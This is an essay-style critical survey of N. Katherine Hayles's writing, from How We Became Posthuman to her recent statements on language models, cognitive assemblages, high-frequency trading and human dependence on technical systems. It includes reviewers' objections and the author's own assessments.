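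In Hayles's view, cybernetics had now reached her old problem of articulation from inside science, and she writes that this delighted her. But she thought Maturana and Varela went too far in claiming that no information ever enters an organism from outside, and she still calls the result "twisted-pretzel thinking".

Artificial life, the subject of the third period, includes programs such as Thomas Ray's Tierra, in which short pieces of code copy themselves in a computer's memory with occasional random errors. Some versions copy themselves more successfully than others, so the population evolves. Hayles pays close attention to how researchers describe this. Researchers who call the pieces of code "creatures" have already partly assumed that they are alive.

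### The argument against uploading a mind

Hayles lists four assumptions behind the posthuman view: pattern matters more than the material that carries it; consciousness is a late and minor part of the mind; the body is a kind of prosthesis, which people can extend or replace with other prostheses; and nothing essential separates humans from intelligent machines, so the two can join seamlessly. She does not accept all of these assumptions. She agrees that people have overrated consciousness, but she rejects the idea that bodies are incidental.

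Moravec's surgery depends on pattern mattering more than material. If a person is a pattern of information, and information can move between materials unchanged, then a computer can house the person. Hayles answers that the way a mind thinks depends on the body doing the thinking, so consciousness would not be the same in an entirely different medium.

This is a good reply to Moravec's claim that the patient wakes exactly as before. It is less effective against someone who proposes to simulate the rest of the body too, including the hormones and the gut. If that copy behaved just like the original, Hayles would need another reason to say that anything was missing. Her history cannot provide one, because showing how people came to believe something does not show that it is false.

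She also traces the neglect of the body to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge reads typed answers and tries to tell a human from a machine. Hayles writes that, for Turing, a judge's failure would prove that machines can think. But Turing proposed the game to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to discuss.

Her better observation is that Turing introduced the imitation game with a man and a woman. His biographer Andrew Hodges dismissed this as a red herring, but Hayles points out that Turing presents this version in parallel with the one that uses a human and a machine. Both versions separate the person in the room from the person who appears in the typed words, and she thinks the trouble starts with this separation.

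### Novels as evidence

Hayles holds that novelists can show social and cultural aspects of a technology that scientific papers leave out. In *Limbo* (1952), survivors of a nuclear war try to remove aggression by removing limbs, and men gain status by having all four amputated, but aggression and rank return. Hayles finds in the book Wiener's worry about where a person ends once machines can extend or replace the body.

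Craig Keating of Langara College questioned whether books as obscure as some of these could have carried scientific ideas to the public. The objection is fair for *Limbo*, which was out of print when Brigham reviewed Hayles's book, but weaker for Dick and Stephenson, who have had many readers. An obscure novel can still be evidence of what cybernetics meant to one attentive writer in 1952, though not of how many people thought the same way. Weiss found the use of fiction convincing. Erik Davis, in a review on his page *Mind and Philosophy*, admired the history but thought the book contained too much literary criticism.

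Brigham makes a stronger objection. Hayles is surprised that the four recent novels in her last main chapter remain committed to the independent, rational self. Brigham replies that all four are conventional narratives, and that the novel itself may be a humanist form. Hayles's result would then come from her choice of evidence. Brigham asks why she did not try hypertext fiction, which is a good question because Hayles was already running seminars on hypertext at UCLA.

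Brigham also doubts Hayles's criticism of Maturana on evolution. Hayles thought that Maturana could not easily explain how species change if every organism preserves its own organisation. In Brigham's view, observers see a line of descent only after selection has acted. Brigham seems to be right that self-preservation and evolution are compatible, since an animal can maintain itself throughout its life and still have offspring that differ from it.

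### Weiss on the posthuman self

Weiss accepts most of Hayles's history but attacks the alternative she proposes. He first objects to her use of science. Hayles criticises Maturana for slipping back into the language of objective fact, but she relies on cognitive science and evolutionary psychology to show that the unified self is an illusion, as if their findings did not depend on observers.

Hayles already had the beginnings of an answer, which she called *constrained constructivism*. On this view, culture shapes every scientific model, and no one can step outside human experience to check that a model is correct. But people can discard a model they find inconsistent with experience, as they discarded the Earth-centred solar system. Hayles now describes this as her way out of the "Science Wars", the quarrel over whether science is objective, though she published it in 1991, before the best-known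 disputes. Constrained constructivism would allow her to prefer one model of the self to another, but it does not justify her writing about people's "true nature".

Weiss also points out that Hayles uses one of her own distinctions loosely. Hayles defines *the body* as a general, idealised form and *embodiment* as the particular, varying reality. For instance, a wave goodbye belongs to a particular arm, while a written description of the wave can circulate without it. In her conclusion, however, "the body" means the product of human evolution. She could fix this by changing a few words.

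His charge that she brings back the dualism of matter and pattern is harder to settle. Hayles can distinguish the two without claiming that they ever exist apart. But she insists that the body's resistance keeps human beings from merging completely with machines, without saying where the limit lies, and Weiss asks what would prevent a gradual merger, one device at a time.

He also thinks she offers a false choice between the self-owning individual of Hobbes and Locke and her own distributed self. David Hume was already doubting the unified self in the eighteenth century, and more recent thinkers such as Daniel Dennett have argued that a coherent self is compatible with cognitive science. Hayles says she is dealing with only one version of the human, but her conclusion compares the posthuman with that version alone.

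She does not appear to have answered Keating, Brigham or Weiss by name. In *How We Became Posthuman: Ten Years On*, a 2010 interview for the journal *Paragraph*, she revisited the book's main arguments and discussed how technology and culture had changed since. In her 2025 essay she stands by her defence of embodiment and her preference for MacKay over Shannon, and adds that embodiment became crucial to her later work.

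Weiss considers agency the most serious problem. Hayles writes about the pleasure of joining with machines, and he replies that the pleasure depends on choosing to join. Someone who suddenly discovers they are part of such a system might feel terror instead. Hayles says early in the book that agency and choice need serious attention. Her argument requires only that conscious control is more limited than people suppose, but in the conclusion she calls it an illusion. She also wants readers to reject a future in which people treat their bodies as "fashion accessories" and to work for one that accepts human limits. If conscious control is an illusion, it is unclear how readers could choose between the two.

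## From electronic texts to machine cognition: the books and interviews since 2002

In *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles argued that information always has a physical form, and in *Writing Machines* (2002) she applied the idea to books. She defined a *technotext* as a literary work whose physical form carries part of its argument, and she and the designer Anne Burdick made the book itself one. In the interview by Hayles and Larsen, she says that bending the pages one way makes the word "WRITING" appear on the book's long edge, and bending them the other way makes "MACHINES" appear.

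A work on a screen also responds to its reader. Hayles once asked a class to compare *Frankenstein* with *Patchwork Girl*, Shelley Jackson's 1995 hypertext. The students knew the novel would take ten or twenty hours but thought they could read the hypertext in less than one. A single route through it leaves about 95 percent of the text unread, so Hayles split the class into teams, each of which followed every link in one section. The software partly determines what a reader finds in such a work, and a critic has to work out what the software is doing.

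Hayles turned to software in *My Mother Was a Computer* (2005), whose title recalls the time when "computer" was a job, often a woman's. Programmers and machines both read code, so Hayles had to consider what a machine does when it reads. A person can ignore the words "delete this file", but a computer that runs the equivalent command deletes the file. *Electronic Literature* (2008) surveys works made for the computer and the methods critics need for them.

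*How We Think* (2012) is about how people and their tools change each other, a process Hayles calls *technogenesis*. Following the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, she later told Damiani that taming fire led to changes in the jaw and tongue, and so to language. The term covers very different timescales, though. Jaws changed by natural selection over many thousands of years, while a student who starts skimming web pages has only learned a habit. Scannell's *How We Think About Technology (Without Thinking About Politics)* makes another criticism, as its title suggests, that Hayles neglects politics. In *Postprint* (2021), Hayles returned to the printed book and argued that it too is now a product of computation.

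### Cognition without consciousness

By 2012 Hayles had treated machines as readers and as partners in human development, but she had no general account of what they do with information until *Unthought* (2017). She defines cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with ...", a definition Daniel Punday quotes in *Algorithm, Thought, and the Humanities* (Electronic Book Review, 2018).

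The word "contexts" recalls Donald MacKay's side of the argument about information, since the same signal can mean different things to different receivers. For Hayles, interpretation requires a choice between alternatives, by which she doesn't mean free will. A tree that moves its leaves to catch more sunlight is carrying out "behaviors programmed into the genetic code", and she counts that as choosing. A glacier can't choose a sunny plain over a shady valley, so it has no cognition. Hayles calls living things and many technical systems *cognizers*, a category that excludes material processes and inanimate objects. She keeps the word "thinking" for high-level reasoning that often uses language.

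*Nonconscious cognition* is the fast processing of information below awareness. It lets people sit in a chair or lift a fork without working out how. Hayles told Damiani that it also makes sense of information too noisy for consciousness, and passes on whatever may need attention. A signal that consciousness doesn't take up fades after about half a second. Nonconscious cognition differs from Freud's unconscious, which is made of material that a conscious mind has repressed and so can't exist before consciousness. Nonconscious cognition evolved earlier than consciousness, which depends on it.

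Hayles tests this on two novels. The narrator of Tom McCarthy's *Remainder* has to relearn ordinary movements deliberately after an accident, and the aliens in Peter Watts's *Blindsight* are highly intelligent but not conscious. In BSLS's *Hayles, N. Katherine, Unthought* (2018), the reviewer Romén Reyes-Pechl considers this chapter the high point of the first half. He also notes that the word "unthought" never appears after the first page.

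### Who decides when a fund sells shares

A *cognitive assemblage* is an arrangement of people, other organisms and machines that divide the interpreting and deciding among them. A military drone, for example, keeps itself level while a pilot steers it, and Hayles also includes the commanders, lawyers and presidential staff behind the mission in the assemblage.

Her longest example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell faster than any person could. Reyes-Pechl admits he couldn't properly follow that chapter, so an invented example may help. A pension fund wants to sell 50,000 shares at about $20.00 each.

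| Time taken | Who or what interprets | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Days | The fund's manager reads the company's accounts | Sell 50,000 shares |
| Seconds to minutes | A broker's program tracks how heavily the shares are trading | Split the sale into small orders and time each one |
| Under a millisecond | A trading firm's program treats the small orders as signs of a large seller | Cut its offer from $20.00 to $19.99 |
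| Microseconds | The exchange's computer compares prices and arrival times | Match particular buyers and sellers |
| Hours | Staff at the trading firm review the day's results | Keep the program or change it |

Suppose the fund has sold 10,000 shares when the price drops, and it sells the other 40,000 at $19.99 instead of $20.00, receiving $400 less. No person chose the lower price, which was set by a program that people had decided to run. Hayles calls this pattern "punctuated agency." People act before and after an interval in which algorithms draw inferences and make decisions in milliseconds.

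Other firms' programs react to the same price cut, and further programs react to them, so Hayles compares the market to a swarm. She doubts that regulation can solve the resulting problems, because finance now depends so heavily on the algorithms. Punday finds this too pessimistic and points out that Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton both proposed taxes on such trading in 2016. The proposals don't show that a tax would work, but Punday's general point seems right, because people set the rules of an exchange. At least one American exchange delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds to reduce the advantage of speed.

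### How much does the definition explain?

A thermostat, a bacterium swimming towards sugar and a pension fund manager all take in information and respond in one of several ways. If all three are cognitive, we learn very little about any of them by calling them that. The useful facts about the share sale are who acted, how fast and by what rule, and someone could describe these just as well without calling the exchange's computer a cognizer.

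It also isn't obvious why a tree has a choice and a glacier doesn't, since physical causes turn the tree's leaves towards the sun just as gravity pulls the glacier downhill. Hayles's reference to the genetic code suggests a reply. Evolution favoured trees that caught more light, so a tree's response can succeed or fail, while a glacier's movement can't. This reply is defensible, but it depends on function more than choice. A trading program gets its function from the people who built it, which makes its cognition less independent than a tree's.

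Hayles has two answers to the charge that she stretches the word "cognition". The first is that her definition excludes some things. The abstract of Larsen's (2026) review mentions the "panpsychic realities" of her views in *Bacteria to AI*, but panpsychists hold that mind is present throughout matter, and Hayles says that rocks are not cognitive. The second is that cognition is a spectrum, so calling something cognitive is only the start, and the work lies in comparing what different cognizers can do. This is a fair answer if the comparisons follow, since the definition selects what to study but does not explain it.

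Punday calls Hayles's framework "flexible and provocative" and doesn't accuse her of stretching the word. But he twice calls the technical systems she discusses "noncognitive", when her main point is that they are cognitive but not conscious. Her terms are evidently easy to confuse, even for a sympathetic reader.

Punday objects mainly to how Hayles brings science into the humanities. She criticises the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John McDowell, who disagreed over how far reason pervades everyday skills such as opening a door, because neither cited experiments. Punday replies that philosophers have always worked by argument and thought experiment, and that a concept changes when it moves from one discipline to another. He also sees an inconsistency in Hayles wanting scientific findings to settle disputes while saying that every description depends on a theory. Her complaint that humanists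 prefer "exploring problematics" to finding answers echoes what a colleague told Kaye at Dartmouth. Punday answers that open questions sound to him like the core of the humanities.

Hayles is right that the philosophers should have looked at the experimental evidence, but it would not have ended their argument. Experiments can show that people open doors without attending to their hands, but whether that skill counts as rational depends on what "rational" means.

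### What *Bacteria to AI* adds

*Unthought* already credited all living things with cognition. In *Bacteria to AI* (2025), Hayles asks how human, nonhuman and artificial cognition are related, and calls her scheme the *integrated cognitive framework*. Her motive is partly ecological. She told Damiani that the belief that human cognition is superior has helped cause the present environmental crises.

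The framework starts with very simple organisms. Many bacteria keep short pieces of DNA from viruses that have attacked them and use these to recognise and cut up the same virus when it returns. Biologists turned this defence into a tool for gene editing. Hayles sees the tool as a joint product of bacterial and technical cognition, and as an example of *technosymbiosis*, a close relationship between humans, nonhumans and technical devices. She also extends cognition to viruses, which is more contentious because many biologists don't consider viruses alive.

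She also revises her old quarrel with Maturana and Varela, who claimed that no information enters an organism from outside. In *Symbiosis From Bacteria to AI with N. Katherine Hayles* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, she says she prefers the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's version. It keeps what was useful in the earlier theory but allows a system to take in information, which the system then processes only in its own terms. A doctor, for instance, listens to a patient's story and sorts it into medical categories such as anaemia or heart trouble.

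Hayles does not go as far as some theorists of symbiosis, who dissolve the boundary between an organism and its surroundings. She told Damiani that Anna Karenina's decision to throw herself under a train is terrible for the bacteria inside her, so Anna must have made it as an individual.

In the same interview, she said that nonhuman cells in the body outnumber human ones about ten to one. That figure is out of date. In 2016 the biologists Ron Sender, Shai Fuchs and Ron Milo estimated that a typical adult man has about 38 trillion bacteria and 30 trillion human cells, a ratio of roughly 1.3 to 1. In the interview with Larsen, published in January 2026, Hayles said only that there are "more" nonhuman cells, which fits the newer estimate, though the margin is so small that it may not be true of everyone. Her argument doesn't depend on the larger number, because people rely on gut bacteria either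 way.

Another of her figures is wrong in the opposite direction. She told Damiani that conscious organisms make up something like five or ten percent of the planet's biomass. A 2018 estimate, on which Milo also worked, put all animals at about 2 billion of the 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things, or under half a percent. Unless plants or microbes are conscious, her figure is too high, and a lower one would have supported her argument better.

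### Language models and meaning

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and Hayles was soon giving talks on how to read its texts. NYU Humanities' *Signs of Artificial Life* announced a talk that set out two extreme views, one that the texts were random recyclings of human writing with no meaning of their own, and the other that they were evidence of sentience, as Blake Lemoine had claimed for Google's LaMDA.

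Hayles (2022), in *Inside the Mind of an AI*, treated GPT-3 as a problem for literary critics. She questioned what she called the null strategy, reading machine text as if a person had written it. In her view, GPT-3 understands some things about meaning but not everything. Hayles (2023), in *Subversion of the Human Aura*, argued that critics should treat its language differently from a person's because GPT-3 has a model only of language, not of the world.

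When Damiani's interview appeared on 14 April 2025, Hayles already considered parts of *Bacteria to AI* "already obsolete". Since writing it, she had learned that many language models relied on heuristics, quick rules that work well enough, rather than on reasoning as such. She also thought machine text put close reading, the detailed study of how a text's words work together, in doubt. In her account, close reading assumes that the writer chose every word for a reason, whereas a language model picks probable words.

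This seems too quick. The New Critics made close reading standard in the mid-twentieth century, and some of them insisted that a poem's meaning did not depend on what its author intended. Hayles's theory also implies that human writers find many of their words nonconsciously. A critic can still ask how the words of a machine's story work together, though inferring a mind or a life behind them would be risky.

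In the podcast of 9 June 2025, Hayles argued strongly that language models create meaning. Her example was how a model represents related words. It stores each word as a long list of numbers, and the difference between "man" and "woman" is often close to the difference between "king" and "queen". With only two numbers per word, man might be (2, 1), woman (2, 8) and king (9, 1). Subtracting man from king and adding woman gives (9, 8), which is where queen should be. Hayles reads a social hierarchy into such patterns, with men above women. The arithmetic shows only a consistent difference, although the text a model learns from may well rank the sexes.

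Her opponents say that words get their meaning from things in the world, so a program that has never touched a tree can't know what "tree" means. Hayles replies that much of a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words. Nobody can touch democracy, and people understand the term mainly through other terms. Her reply works well for abstract words but only partly for words like "tree", and she accepts that a model without a body works under serious constraints. Her last argument, that anyone who uses ChatGPT can see that its answers have meaning, is weaker because her opponents can agree and say that the reader supplies the meaning.

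She also claimed that AI cannot work out the height of a small stack of coins because it has never handled any. This was a poor example, because a model can add up the published thicknesses of three pennies, a dime and a nickel to get 7.86 millimetres. The case supports her other point, that text contains a great deal of knowledge about objects.

Hayles has also wondered whether AI might produce literature with its own aesthetic. She told Damiani that she had spent a few days reading AI novels such as *Dinner Depression* (2019), which made no sense by human standards, and asked whether some might still be better than others. She told Larsen that an essay on AI and literature would appear in *Modern Fiction Studies* in autumn 2025. In *Los humanos han creado un mundo que no controlan por completo* (in the Uruguayan weekly Brecha, 23 October 2026), she described nearly the opposite tendency.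 She said that language models' prose drifts towards the average because they predict the most likely next word, while the human archive is full of idiosyncratic uses of language. The incoherence of the 2019 novels was therefore probably a weakness of early programs rather than the beginning of a new aesthetic.

### Control and risk

Hayles has never held that people fully control the systems they work with. In 2017 she doubted that they fully controlled trading algorithms, but she thought humanities scholars could help shape cognitive assemblages if they learned more about computing. She called these assemblages "inherently political" because they bring together people and institutions with different kinds of power.

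Her 2025 statements are broader. In April, speaking to Damiani, she called it "a disastrous mistake" to think that human agency is the only kind at work in a cognitive assemblage. She said that the growing interaction between biology and technology, as in gene editing, brings "enormous opportunities and existential risks", and that human evolution will from now on be inseparable from that of AI. In June, on The Good Robot, she spoke of AI's "tremendous future prospects" and "serious risks". She pointed out that symbiosis in biology includes parasitism, so technosymbiosis can include harm. She remained "resolutely optimistic", partly because she thinks resignation achieves nothing.

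In that podcast she also said that neural networks are the only software that isn't predictable, and that engineers had designed them to be unpredictable. Engineers do often add some randomness to a model's choice of words, and they can turn it off. The more serious unpredictability is a side effect of training a network to perform well, which leaves it with billions of numbers whose combined effect nobody can easily foresee. This matters for control because engineers can't remove that side effect as easily as something they added on purpose.

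On 9 October 2026, Gardels (2026) reported in *We Are Already Post-Human* on a more recent podcast in which Hayles said that chips, routers and other devices have become the "controllers, processors and disseminators" of the information people live by. If they all failed, advanced societies could not move food, fly aircraft or run the stock market. Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, concludes that this symbiosis between people and devices blurs the question of who or what is in control. Two weeks later, Brecha took its headline from Hayles's statement that humans have created a world they do not completely control.

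These warnings are more about dependence than about hostile machines. Hayles does not say in these interviews how AI might cause a catastrophe, or how likely she thinks one is. Her account also leaves unclear who is responsible when things go wrong. In the share sale, decision-making is spread across people and programs, but only the people can answer for the result. The trading firm's staff could have set different limits or left the program switched off.
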